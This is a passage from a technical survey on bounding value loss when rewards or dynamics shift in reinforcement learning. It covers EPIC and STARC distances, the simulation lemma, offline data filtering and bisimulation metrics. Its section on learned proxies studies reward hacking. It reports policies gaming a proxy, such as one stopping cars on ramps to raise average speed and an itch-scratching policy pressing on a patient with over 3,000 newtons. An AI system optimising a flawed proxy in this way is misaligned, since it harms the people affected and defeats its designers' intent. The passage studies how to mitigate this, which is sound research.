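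Suppose the target has the original rewards for X and Y, and the source has the same rewards with the signs reversed. Both also give a reward of 1,000 for choosing to stay in X but landing in Y, which never happens. The best policy in the source is to keep moving back and forth, but this earns nothing in the target and is the worst policy there. If EPIC's coverage weights all eight combinations of state, action and next state equally, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation and the distance is only 0.0025. EPIC's bound still holds, because the 1,000 also inflates the size of the reward function and pushes the bound above 1,000, but it is useless here because no policy can lose more than 20. STARC ignores the reward for the impossible transition and gives the largest possible distance.

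EPIC also gives no lower bound on the value gap, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance that ignores the dynamics could give one. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, and the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same, so the gap is zero however far apart the two rewards are.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments. Each environment had γ = 0.95, with 32 states and 4 actions, few enough that the optimal policies could be calculated. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line would explain about 61% of the variation in regret for EPIC and DARD, and 73% for STARC.

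How size and distance were measured also mattered. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones raised STARC's figure to 0.873. Combining EPIC's standard form with measures based on the largest entry reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

STARC is harder to use in large environments because it requires an estimate of V and either the dynamics or samples from them. Skalse and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since any agent that can learn by trial and error can also collect samples. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Estimates of the distance can also be inaccurate. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and its shaped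 version, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly. A STARC distance also applies only to the dynamics used to calculate it, whereas EPIC's bound covers other dynamics too.

EPIC needs rewards for far more transitions than an agent usually makes. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues add more averages to the standard form so that it tolerates missing transitions, and their distance separated the rewards of different agents better than EPIC and DARD did.

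EPIC distance was almost uncorrelated with benchmark score in a recent practical test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots, trains policies on them and revises the rewards. It reports the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the one supplied with the environment. On ten manipulation tasks the average distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, much lower than the 0.65 for random rewards. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four other control tasks. The coverage came from a competent policy alone, the sort of narrow sample that Gleave and colleagues advise against. Training was also short, so scores may have depended more on how easily a policy could learn from a reward than on what was optimal under it.

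The supplied reward may itself be wrong. In the same study, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Rewards learned from data

The source reward is often a proxy, an imperfect version of the target reward the designer intended. When a proxy is learned from data, its average error must be low enough to rule out Fluri and colleagues' error-regret mismatch, and how low depends on the data. If the average error is ε and the rarest state-action pair makes up a share p of the data, the proxy is wrong by at most ε/p on any pair, so the value gap is at most 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). For any fixed ε above zero, however, there are data distributions in which some pair is so rare that the proxy can be disastrously wrong about it while the average error stays within ε. If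 the data omit a pair altogether, the proxy can be wrong about it by any amount even when the average error is zero.

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on human comparisons of responses and then optimise the language model against it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same mismatch in this setting.

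In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the true reward gained by optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they measured how often the proxy preferred the right response and how much of the possible improvement in true reward it delivered. The correlation between these two measures was 0.75 when the policy picked the response the proxy scored highest out of several, and 0.64 after reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses. Random label flips are also a mild test, since real reward models can share systematic errors that optimisation exploits.

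Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, because trained policies are seldom optimal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the initial policy produces, even if it ranks those outputs accurately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors help, because training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre responses that the initial model often writes, and a proxy that scores those responses too low steers the policy away from them. Such errors could not improve a policy that was already optimal for the true reward.

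Shang and colleagues also show that errors on responses the initial model rarely writes have little effect on training for a limited time. For this guarantee to hold, the probability of those responses must shrink exponentially as training time grows. The result is therefore compatible with that of Fluri and colleagues, because a rare error that is harmless in a short run can still be ruinous in a longer one.

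Some researchers update the proxy as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples that resemble the current policy's responses. It reports better summaries and chat replies than baseline methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a mistaken proxy using human preferences between trajectories and bounds the cumulative regret.

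### Staying close to a known policy

A more common remedy is regularised training, which penalises the policy for moving away from a base policy. In language models, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this works if the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and extreme errors are sufficiently rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are more common, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward, because it only needs to move a little probability to responses with huge errors, which barely increases the KL penalty. Fluri and colleagues also prove that regularisation doesn't remove the error-regret mismatch in general.

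Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising changes in occupancy instead. They call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They prove that

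(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are per step and relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy is from the base policy's. It is the ratio of new to base occupancy, averaged over the new occupancy, minus 1. The result applies only if the base policy has nonzero occupancy wherever the new policy does.

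In the earlier single-state example, the true rewards are 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, but the learned reward wrongly gives C 1.5. Suppose the base policy chooses C once in a thousand steps and otherwise splits evenly between A and B. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward is 0.89, but optimising it means always choosing C, which lowers the true reward from 0.80 per step to 0. For always choosing C, χ² is 999 and the right-hand side of the formula is −8.2, which guarantees no gain. For always choosing B, χ² is about 1 and the right-hand side is 0.58, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.06 per step; the actual gain is 0.10. A trainer who maximises the right-hand side would therefore prefer B to C without knowing the true rewards.

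Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the unregularised policy stopped cars on a motorway's entry ramps so that the others could drive faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
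| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose task shows why occupancy matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In a chatbot that gives a single response, actions and occupancy are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. χ² did slightly better there, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81 for KL.

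A policy can beat the base policy without closing much of the value gap. The occupancy penalty recovered about 85% of the difference between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who has only a proxy reward couldn't identify that strength.

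Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee too weak against the worst possible true reward. They calculate the exact worst case over all reward functions with a given correlation, mean and spread under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In the example with A, B and C, their formula guarantees a gain of 0.078 per step for always choosing B, up from 0.06. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Their guarantee has the same restriction on where the policy may go. If the base policy never takes an action in some state, the correlation places no limit on the true reward for taking it there, so the worst case for a policy that does is arbitrarily bad.

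## When the dynamics change

Unlike a reward shift, a dynamics shift can change a fixed policy's occupancy, because the same actions can lead to different states. The standard bound on the resulting change in value is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced for a problem in exploration in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their agent plans with a model it estimates from experience, so they needed to know how far a policy's value in an approximate model can be from its true value.

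### The simulation lemma

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ again be the largest change in any reward. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the source and target probabilities of every next state, and let ε be the largest such sum. In its usual modern form, the lemma states that for every policy π and every starting state

|Vₛ(π) − Vₜ(π)| ≤ δ/(1 − γ) + γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

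The proof uses the same recursion as for reward shifts, and the immediate rewards again differ by at most δ. The expected next values can differ because the agent lands in a different state, or because the same state has a different value in the two tasks.

A sum of ε means that a share ε/2 of the probability has moved from some next states to others, since the sum counts each move twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving this share changes the expected next value by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). If D is the largest same-policy difference in any state, then

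D ≤ δ + γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma. The transition term contains 1/(1 − γ) twice. One wrong transition can cost the agent everything it would have earned from then on, and a wrong transition can happen at every step.

Suppose γ = 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100, and suppose there is no reward error and ε = 0.02. Then at most one transition in a hundred leads to a different state, but the lemma allows a difference of 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.0001) = 99.

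### Why the classic proof overcounts

Lobel and Parr found that the recursion counts more displaced probability than exists. In the example, it adds another 1% at every step, as if all of the probability were still in the right place, so after 200 steps it counts 200% as displaced.

They instead track the overlap between the two tasks' state distributions. The overlap at a given step is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the state's two probabilities. It starts at 1 because both runs begin in the same state. Where the runs share probability, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε/2, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ.

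| Steps | Displaced probability, classic proof | Displaced probability, overlap argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | at most 9.6% |
| 100 | 100% | at most 63.4% |
| 200 | 200% | at most 86.6% |

The shared probability earns rewards that differ by at most δ. The displaced probability can earn 1 per step in one task and 0 in the other. Adding these differences over all steps, with discounting, gives

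|Vₛ(π) − Vₜ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

In the example, this is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 49.75. The same sum with the classic proof's percentages gives 99 again, so the whole improvement comes from counting the displaced probability correctly.

Lobel and Parr also give a pair of tasks that reaches the new bound exactly. There are two states, one paying 1 per step and the other 0. In the source, the agent stays forever in whichever state it starts in. In the target, the paying state has a 1% chance at each step of dropping the agent into the other one, from which it never returns. Starting in the paying state is worth 100 in the source and 50.25 in the target. The transition error works like a lower discount factor, 0.9801 instead of 0.99. (To include a reward error, let the paying state pay 1 − δ in the target.)

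The classic bound is the best linear approximation to the tight one when errors are small, so the two nearly agree if ε/2 is much smaller than 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr also derive a version of the tight bound for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. For 100 steps and ε = 0.02, the classic bound is 49.5 and the tight one is 36.6.

### Doubling the bound for optimal policies

The three-term identity implies that the value gap is at most twice the simulation lemma's bound. The table uses γ = 0.99 and no reward error. In this setting, no policy can lose more than 100.

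| ε | Classic bound, one policy | Tight bound, one policy | Twice the tight bound (value gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 | 181.7 |

At ε = 0.02, the improved bound guarantees only that the old policy loses no more than 99.5 points out of 100. It guarantees a loss below 2 points only if the new dynamics send at most one transition in 10,000 to a different state.

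A better proof would not help here, because some pairs of tasks really do have a value gap of 99.5. Give the agent a starting state with two actions, A and B, and two further states that it can never leave. One of these, the jackpot, pays 1 per step, and the other, the dead end, pays 0. After either action the agent stays in the starting state, except as follows:

| Action | Reward | Exception in the source | Exception in the target |
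|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% chance of the dead end | none |
| B | 0.01 | 1% chance of the jackpot | 1% chance of the dead end |

In the source, always choosing A and always choosing B are both optimal, each worth 50.25, so training may produce either. In the target, always choosing A is worth 100 and always choosing B is worth 0.5. Raising B's reward slightly above 0.01 would make always choosing B the only optimal policy in the source and barely change the gap.

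In these tasks, unusually, every misplaced transition leads to the best or worst state. By contrast, a simulator with slightly wrong friction puts a robot's foot a few millimetres from where it would really land, and the two positions usually have about the same value. However, ε counts both kinds of error equally.

### Total variation or summed difference

Papers measure transition error in two ways that differ by a factor of 2. Lobel and Parr use the summed absolute difference. *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses total variation distance, which is half that sum. Mistaking the 0.02 above for a total variation distance raises the classic bound from 99 to 198 and the tight one from 49.7 to 66.4.

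The labels papers give to their measures of shift are not always reliable. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the caption of the results table describes the measure as a bound on total variation, but the formal definition uses the summed difference.

The constants also depend on the range of the rewards. For rewards between −r and r, *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total variation distance by 2γr/(1 − γ)², and *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the summed difference by γr/(1 − γ)². Both products are the transition term of the classic lemma.

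Chandak and colleagues apply the lemma to environments that drift from one episode to the next, as when a robot's battery wears out. They call the resulting bound "quite large" unless the environment hardly changes, and instead forecast a policy's performance from its past trend. They also describe the bound as tight, but their example sets γ to 0, so the next state has no effect on the return and the example tests only the reward term. For larger γ, Lobel and Parr's result shows that the transition term is larger than necessary.

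### What the errors cost exactly

The simulation lemma is an exact equation until a worst case is taken to turn it into a bound, and Jamieson presents it in its exact form in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. The same-policy difference is a sum over the states and actions that the policy visits in one task. Each term is γ times the difference between the expected value of the next state under the two sets of dynamics, with the values taken from the other task. An error in the dynamics therefore adds nothing to the difference if the policy never encounters it, or if it only replaces one next state with another of equal value.

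In Lobel and Parr's pair of tasks, the policy has a 1% chance per step of dropping out of the rewarding state in the target, and each drop loses the 100 that state is worth in the source. With a discount of 0.99, this lowers the policy's value by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 for each step in that state. The policy spends 50.25 discounted steps there in the target, so its value is 0.99 × 50.25 = 49.75 lower than in the source.

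Xu and colleagues point out that the values in this equation can come from the source task, where data are easy to collect, and only the average over visited states requires data from the target. They use the equation to train a policy and a simulator together, adjusting the simulator's dynamics towards the target's as the policy gathers data in both the simulator and the target.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives an exact decomposition of the value gap itself for two tasks that differ in both rewards and dynamics. It needs two quantities for each state and action, both based on the source values of the old policy:

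- m is the source value of taking the action once and then following the old policy, minus the source value of the state. It is never positive, because the old policy is optimal in the source.
- g is the overestimate that comes from using source figures in the target. It is the source reward plus γ times the expected source value of the next state under the source dynamics, minus the same expression with the target's reward and dynamics.

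Let dₛ and dₜ be the occupancies of the source-optimal and target-optimal policies, now both measured in the target and without the factor of 1 − γ. Then

value gap = Σ dₜ · m + Σ dₛ · g − Σ dₜ · g

The sum containing m measures how much the target-optimal policy's actions lose according to the source values. It reduces the gap, like the margin in the three-term identity. The sum with dₛ adds up the overestimates along the old policy's path. The last sum does the same for the target-optimal policy. Its minus sign means that the gap grows when the source values underestimate that policy's actions. If only the rewards change, g is the reward difference, and the formula becomes the exact one for reward shifts.

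In the jackpot example, g is 0.99 for B, because B has a 1% chance of leading to a jackpot worth 100 in the source and to nothing in the target. Always B chooses B for 50.25 discounted steps in the target, so overvaluing this wrong action adds 49.75 to the gap. For A, g is about −0.50, because A has a 1% chance of losing 50.25 in the source but not in the target. Always A chooses A for 100 discounted steps, so undervaluing this right action adds another 49.75. The two actions tie in the source, so m is zero and the total gap is 99.5.

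If reward and transition errors cancel within g for every state and action, the value gap is zero no matter how much the dynamics differ. So in principle, an engineer can compensate for wrong dynamics by changing the source rewards.

Wei also derives a bound from the decomposition, using average errors over the target-optimal policy's occupancy instead of the largest errors. As before, the reward error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and the transition error by 1/(1 − γ)², but both are now also multiplied by C + 1, where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' occupancies. C is infinite in the jackpot example because the old policy always takes an action that the target-optimal policy never takes. Wei cautions that the bound can be far too conservative because it ignores cancellation.

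### Errors that training seeks out

A policy trained in a simulator scores well there partly because it acts well and partly because the simulator's mistakes favour it. Training selects for both, so the old policy's path tends to pass through states and actions with a large g. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that the usual practice of fitting a simulator to minimise average prediction error misses this problem. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to repeat.

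They also reject matching only the optimal value, because two tasks can have the same optimal value but no near-optimal policies in common. But matching every detail of the environment wastes effort. If a television shows static in the background, a simulator that leaves out the static still predicts the value of every policy perfectly.

One method chooses the simulator whose largest same-policy difference, over all policies, is as small as possible. By the doubling argument, the value gap of a policy trained in that simulator is then at most twice this difference. The exact form of the simulation lemma expresses the same-policy difference as a sum of one-step errors along a policy's path, so finding the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the one-step error as the reward. The algorithm alternates between finding such a policy and collecting real data along that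 policy's path. In continuous control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for decisions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator performed nearly optimally in the true environment.

### Choosing which source data to use

Often the engineer can't collect new data and has only a large dataset recorded under the source dynamics and a small one recorded under the target dynamics. Training on fixed datasets like these is called offline reinforcement learning. Merging the two datasets trains the policy partly on transitions that misrepresent the target. To reduce this problem, some methods correct the rewards in the source data to offset the shift, some generate artificial target data, and others discard the source transitions that look least plausible in the target.

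The usual justification for such filtering is the simulation lemma: the smaller the transition error in the remaining data, the smaller the same-policy difference. Qiao and colleagues object that this is the wrong quantity to reduce. A policy that falls over immediately in both tasks has a same-policy difference near zero. They bound the trained policy's loss in the target instead, by a sum of three terms:

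- the policy's shortfall in the source, compared with the best policy that the source data can support
- (2γ + 2)r/(1 − γ)² times the largest total variation distance between the dynamics
- a constant for the limits of the source data

The transition term is essentially the doubled simulation lemma and is just as loose. With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and a total variation distance of 0.01, it comes to 398, although returns can only range from −100 to 100. The bound is useful for its first term, which indicates that a filter should also keep data from which the policy can learn to act well.

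The DVDF method gives each source transition two scores. One comes from a model trained to recognise transitions that fit the target dynamics. The other is the estimated advantage of the action taken, meaning how much better it is than the usual behaviour in that state, according to a policy trained beforehand on the source data. DVDF averages the two, with 70% of the weight on the dynamics score, and keeps the higher-scoring half of each batch.

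A simulated one-legged hopper illustrates the problem. The extra data were half a million random movements recorded with the normal body and half a million expert movements recorded with an enlarged head. IGDF, an existing filter that selects data by dynamics alone, kept only random movements. DVDF kept some of both. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the policy trained with IGDF scored 39 on the normal hopper, and the one trained with DVDF scored 67.

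The main test used four simulated robots, with five levels of data quality for each. The robots' joints had a smaller range of movement in one task than in the other. Qiao and colleagues added their value score to two dynamics-based filters, IGDF and OTDF.

| Method | Total score over 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Merging all the data | 950 |
| IGDF | 1,002 |
| IGDF with value score | 1,165 |
| OTDF | 987 |
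| OTDF with value score | 1,172 |

Filtering by dynamics alone improved on plain merging by only about 4% to 5%. Adding the value score raised the totals by a further 16.3% and 18.8%, though it lowered performance on four tasks with each filter. Using the value score alone also worked less well than combining it with dynamics filtering.

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) addresses tasks whose dynamics may match in some regions and differ in others. Its method, LoDADA, groups transitions with similar next states into clusters. Within each cluster, a classifier learns to tell source data from target data, and the easier this is, the larger the estimated mismatch. LoDADA keeps 90% of the source data in the best-matching clusters, 80% in the middle ones and 70% in the worst, so that no region is lost entirely.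 It also penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour recorded in the target data.

Xia and colleagues prove a lower bound on the trained policy's return in the target. Its dynamics term contains 1/(1 − γ) only once, while the simulation lemma has it squared, because they assume that the target-optimal policy earns nearly the same return in both tasks. The simulation lemma is used to prove this kind of statement, and the squared factor comes from that proof.

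LoDADA was tested with a million source transitions and only 5,000 from the target, on four simulated robots with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. It had the best score on 18 of the 32 tasks, and its total score was 1,207, against 1,045 for the next best method and 895 for a standard algorithm trained on the merged data. Its advantage over the next best method was larger, at 29%, when the dynamics error varied from region to region, the case it was built for.

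These totals also give a rough idea of how much of the value gap remains. LoDADA averages 38 and plain merging 28, on a scale where an expert trained in the target scores 100. Part of the shortfall comes from the data, which was collected by policies of medium skill, rather than from transfer. At five times normal gravity, all the methods scored below 10 on the hopper and on a two-legged walker. LoDADA's results held up when Xia and colleagues removed half of the 5,000 target transitions, but worsened noticeably when only 10% to 20% remained.

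### What no method can avoid

Wu and colleagues prove limits that apply to every algorithm that combines source data with practice in the target. They consider episodes of H steps without discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner has N recorded source episodes and can run K episodes in the target. The rewards are the same in both tasks, and the next-state distributions differ by at most ν in summed absolute terms. For any algorithm, there are tasks with S states in which the expected loss of the final policy is at least a constant times the smaller of

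H√(SM/K) and H²ν + H√(S/(K/M + N/C))

Here C measures how poorly the source data cover what the target-optimal policy does, and M is the smaller of C and the number of actions.

As the amount of source data N grows without limit, the last square root disappears, but H²ν remains. Only more practice in the target can bring the loss below H²ν, through the expression on the left. The factor H² corresponds to the 1/(1 − γ)² of the simulation lemma, so no algorithm can remove the compounding of errors for small shifts. This agrees with Lobel and Parr's bound, which also grows with the square of the horizon as long as the errors are small.

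Wu and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid world with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. If ν is 0.01 and the source data cover the task poorly enough for M to be 4, then H²ν is 4, out of a maximum return of 20. Ignoring constants, the expression on the left falls below 4 after 1,600 target episodes. From then on, target data alone give a better guarantee than unlimited source data could.

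A second result concerns the reward lost while learning and depends on the action gap, defined here separately for each inferior action. Source data on an action can reduce the unavoidable loss only if the accumulated shift, roughly H²ν, is smaller than that action's gap. The data therefore help least in telling apart actions of similar value, although choosing wrongly between them also loses the least reward.

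The learner also needs a rough estimate of the shift's size. Wu and colleagues cite a proof for one-step tasks that, without any such knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that source data will help. The limit also applies to longer tasks, since one-step tasks are a special case of them. Their algorithm takes a bound on the shift as an input. A variant that tries several guesses can have a guarantee up to H√(SA) times worse than that of ordinary learning in the target, where A is the number of actions. DVDF and LoDADA take no such bound and instead estimate the mismatch from the small target dataset. Their benchmark gains are consistent with the proof, which concerns guarantees for every possible pair of tasks, but don't guarantee a gain on a new pair.

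A source task can still help when its optimal policy is useless in the target task. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes learning a set of exploration policies in the simulator, then running them in the real environment to collect data. For tasks whose dynamics have a simple underlying structure, called low-rank, it proves that the amount of real data needed grows only polynomially. This is an exponential improvement over both transferring the simulator's optimal policy directly and learning without a simulator.

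## Distances between whole tasks

The simulation lemma gives full weight to every misdirected transition, even if the agent ends up somewhere just as good. The bisimulation metric weights each one by how much the new state differs from the intended one. Researchers first used the metric to compare states within one task and later extended it to pairs of tasks, including pairs whose states don't correspond one to one.

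### The bisimulation metric

Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. An agent can treat such states as one without losing anything. But a change of 0.001 in a single reward is enough to break the relation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced it with a distance. In its usual form, this is

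d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) }

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that action a leads to from s and from s′. If we picture each probability as a pile of sand, W is the lowest cost of reshaping one set of piles into the other. Moving all the sand from one state to another costs the distance d between them.

The definition is circular, since W depends on d. To solve it, one sets every distance to zero and applies the formula repeatedly. Tao and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. If γ = 0.9 and rewards differ by at most 1, every distance is within 0.01 of its final value after 66 rounds.

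Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a task has three states the agent can never leave. Gold pays 1 per step, silver 0.99 and lead 0. Gold and silver are 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 apart, while gold and lead are 10 apart. Two further states, P and Q, pay nothing themselves and lead to the other three:

| | Gold | Silver | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From P | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| From Q | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Moving a probability of 0.7 from gold to silver and 0.1 from gold to lead turns P into Q with the smallest total of probability times distance, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.07. P and Q are therefore 0.9 × 1.07 = 0.963 apart, which is exactly the difference between their values, 7.2 and 6.237. Total variation distance counts both moves equally and equals 0.8. Assuming that all of this probability moves as far as from gold to lead would allow a difference in value of up to 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2.

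The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the bisimulation distance between them. But the distance can be much larger than the actual difference, because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including those that no sensible policy would choose. If a third action gave a reward of 0 in P and −100 in Q, the two states would be at least 100 apart. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, call this "pessimism" and propose variants of the metric that reduce it.

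### From one task to two

Phillips (2006) applied the metric to transfer by treating the source and target as two disconnected halves of one larger task. Tao and colleagues point out two drawbacks. First, no transition crosses from one half to the other, so the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of a source state and a target state is always 1, even if the tasks are identical. This rules out simple estimates based on total variation. Second, the method also computes distances within each half, so two tasks of 20 states require 1,600 pairs of states, while a direct comparison requires only 400.

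Castro and Precup solve a small task and use the distances to decide which of the small task's actions to take in each state of a large task. According to Tao and colleagues, Castro and Precup's guarantee covers the effect of a single transferred action but not the long-term effect of following the transferred policy.

*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposes two ways to combine the distances between states into one distance between tasks. The Hausdorff distance pairs each state with the nearest state in the other task and takes the largest of the resulting distances. The Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, gives all the states within a task equal weight and takes the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one task's weights into the other's. A plain average over all pairs of states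 would not work because it would give a task a nonzero distance from itself.

In their example, an agent crosses a maze of four squares from the top left to a reward of 10 at the bottom right. A second maze is identical except for an obstacle in the top right square. That square of the open maze is 20 away from every state of the blocked one, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. The other three squares are 10, 5 and 0 away from their counterparts, and the Kantorovich distance is 8.75. A single unusual state affects the Kantorovich distance less, so Song and colleagues prefer it unless the tasks are too large to compute it.

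Neither number determines the value gap here, because the gap depends on which of the two optimal routes through the open maze training finds. A policy that goes down and then right loses nothing in the blocked maze, but one that goes right first runs into the obstacle and never reaches the reward.

Song and colleagues used their distances to choose which old tasks to learn from. Starting from the value functions of similar tasks cut the number of training episodes by more than a third. Lecarpentier and colleagues object that this kind of transfer can slow learning, and that the distances require complete knowledge of both tasks, which an agent meeting a new task doesn't have.

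### The transfer bound

Tao and colleagues proved that the distance between states of different tasks is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality implies that the distance from a simulator to the real system is at most the distance from the simulator to an estimated model plus the distance from that model to the real system.

Their bound on the value gap is 2D/(1 − γ), where D is the largest distance between matched states. It follows from the performance difference lemma. The optimal value of any action differs between the two tasks by at most D. The old policy's action can therefore be worth up to D more in the source than in the target, and the target's best action up to D less, so taking the old action once loses at most 2D. The old policy may lose this much at every step, which gives the factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the policy was already up to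 ℓ short of optimal in the source, the bound rises by (1 + γ)ℓ/(1 − γ), or 19ℓ at γ = 0.9.

In the original single-state example, D is 3 and the bound is 60, ten times the simple bound for reward shifts. Tao and colleagues also give a bound based on total variation for tasks with the same states. This bound can exceed twice the simulation lemma's bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The metric is therefore most useful when probability moves between similar states, such as from gold to silver, or when the two tasks have different states and the lemma doesn't apply.

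To run on a task with different states, a policy needs a state mapping, which assigns each target state the source state whose action the policy will copy. If the actions also differ, the policy needs an action mapping, which translates each source action into a target action. The choice of mappings can matter even when both tasks use the same names for their states and actions.

Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at each step, and the agent presses a left or a right button. In the source task, pressing left on red or right on green gives a reward of 1, and the wrong button gives 0. The target task reverses this rule. γ is again 0.9.

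| State mapping | Action mapping | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour | Same button | 10 |
| Opposite colour | Same button | 0 |
| Same colour | Opposite button | 0 |

Tao and colleagues originally compared each action only with the action of the same name. Red in the source is at distance 1 from red in the target and 0 from green. Matching each colour with itself gives D = 1 and a bound of 20, while matching each with the other gives a bound of 0.

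The same three researchers revised the metric in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* to also cover tasks with different actions. The new version pairs each action with the most similar action in the other task and takes the largest mismatch. The distance from red to red is now 0, because pressing left in the source is equivalent to pressing right in the target. A separate term in the bound accounts for any mismatch between an action and the one the mapping assigns to it. If the agent keeps pressing the same buttons, this term is 1 and the bound is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, which equals the gap.

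The formula 2D/(1 − γ) still holds for the new version if the action mapping always picks the most similar action. According to *A Theoretical Analysis*, mapping each action to itself typically meets this condition when both tasks have the same set of actions. In the lamp game, that mapping doesn't meet the condition, and the formula would wrongly give 0.

### Tests on random tasks

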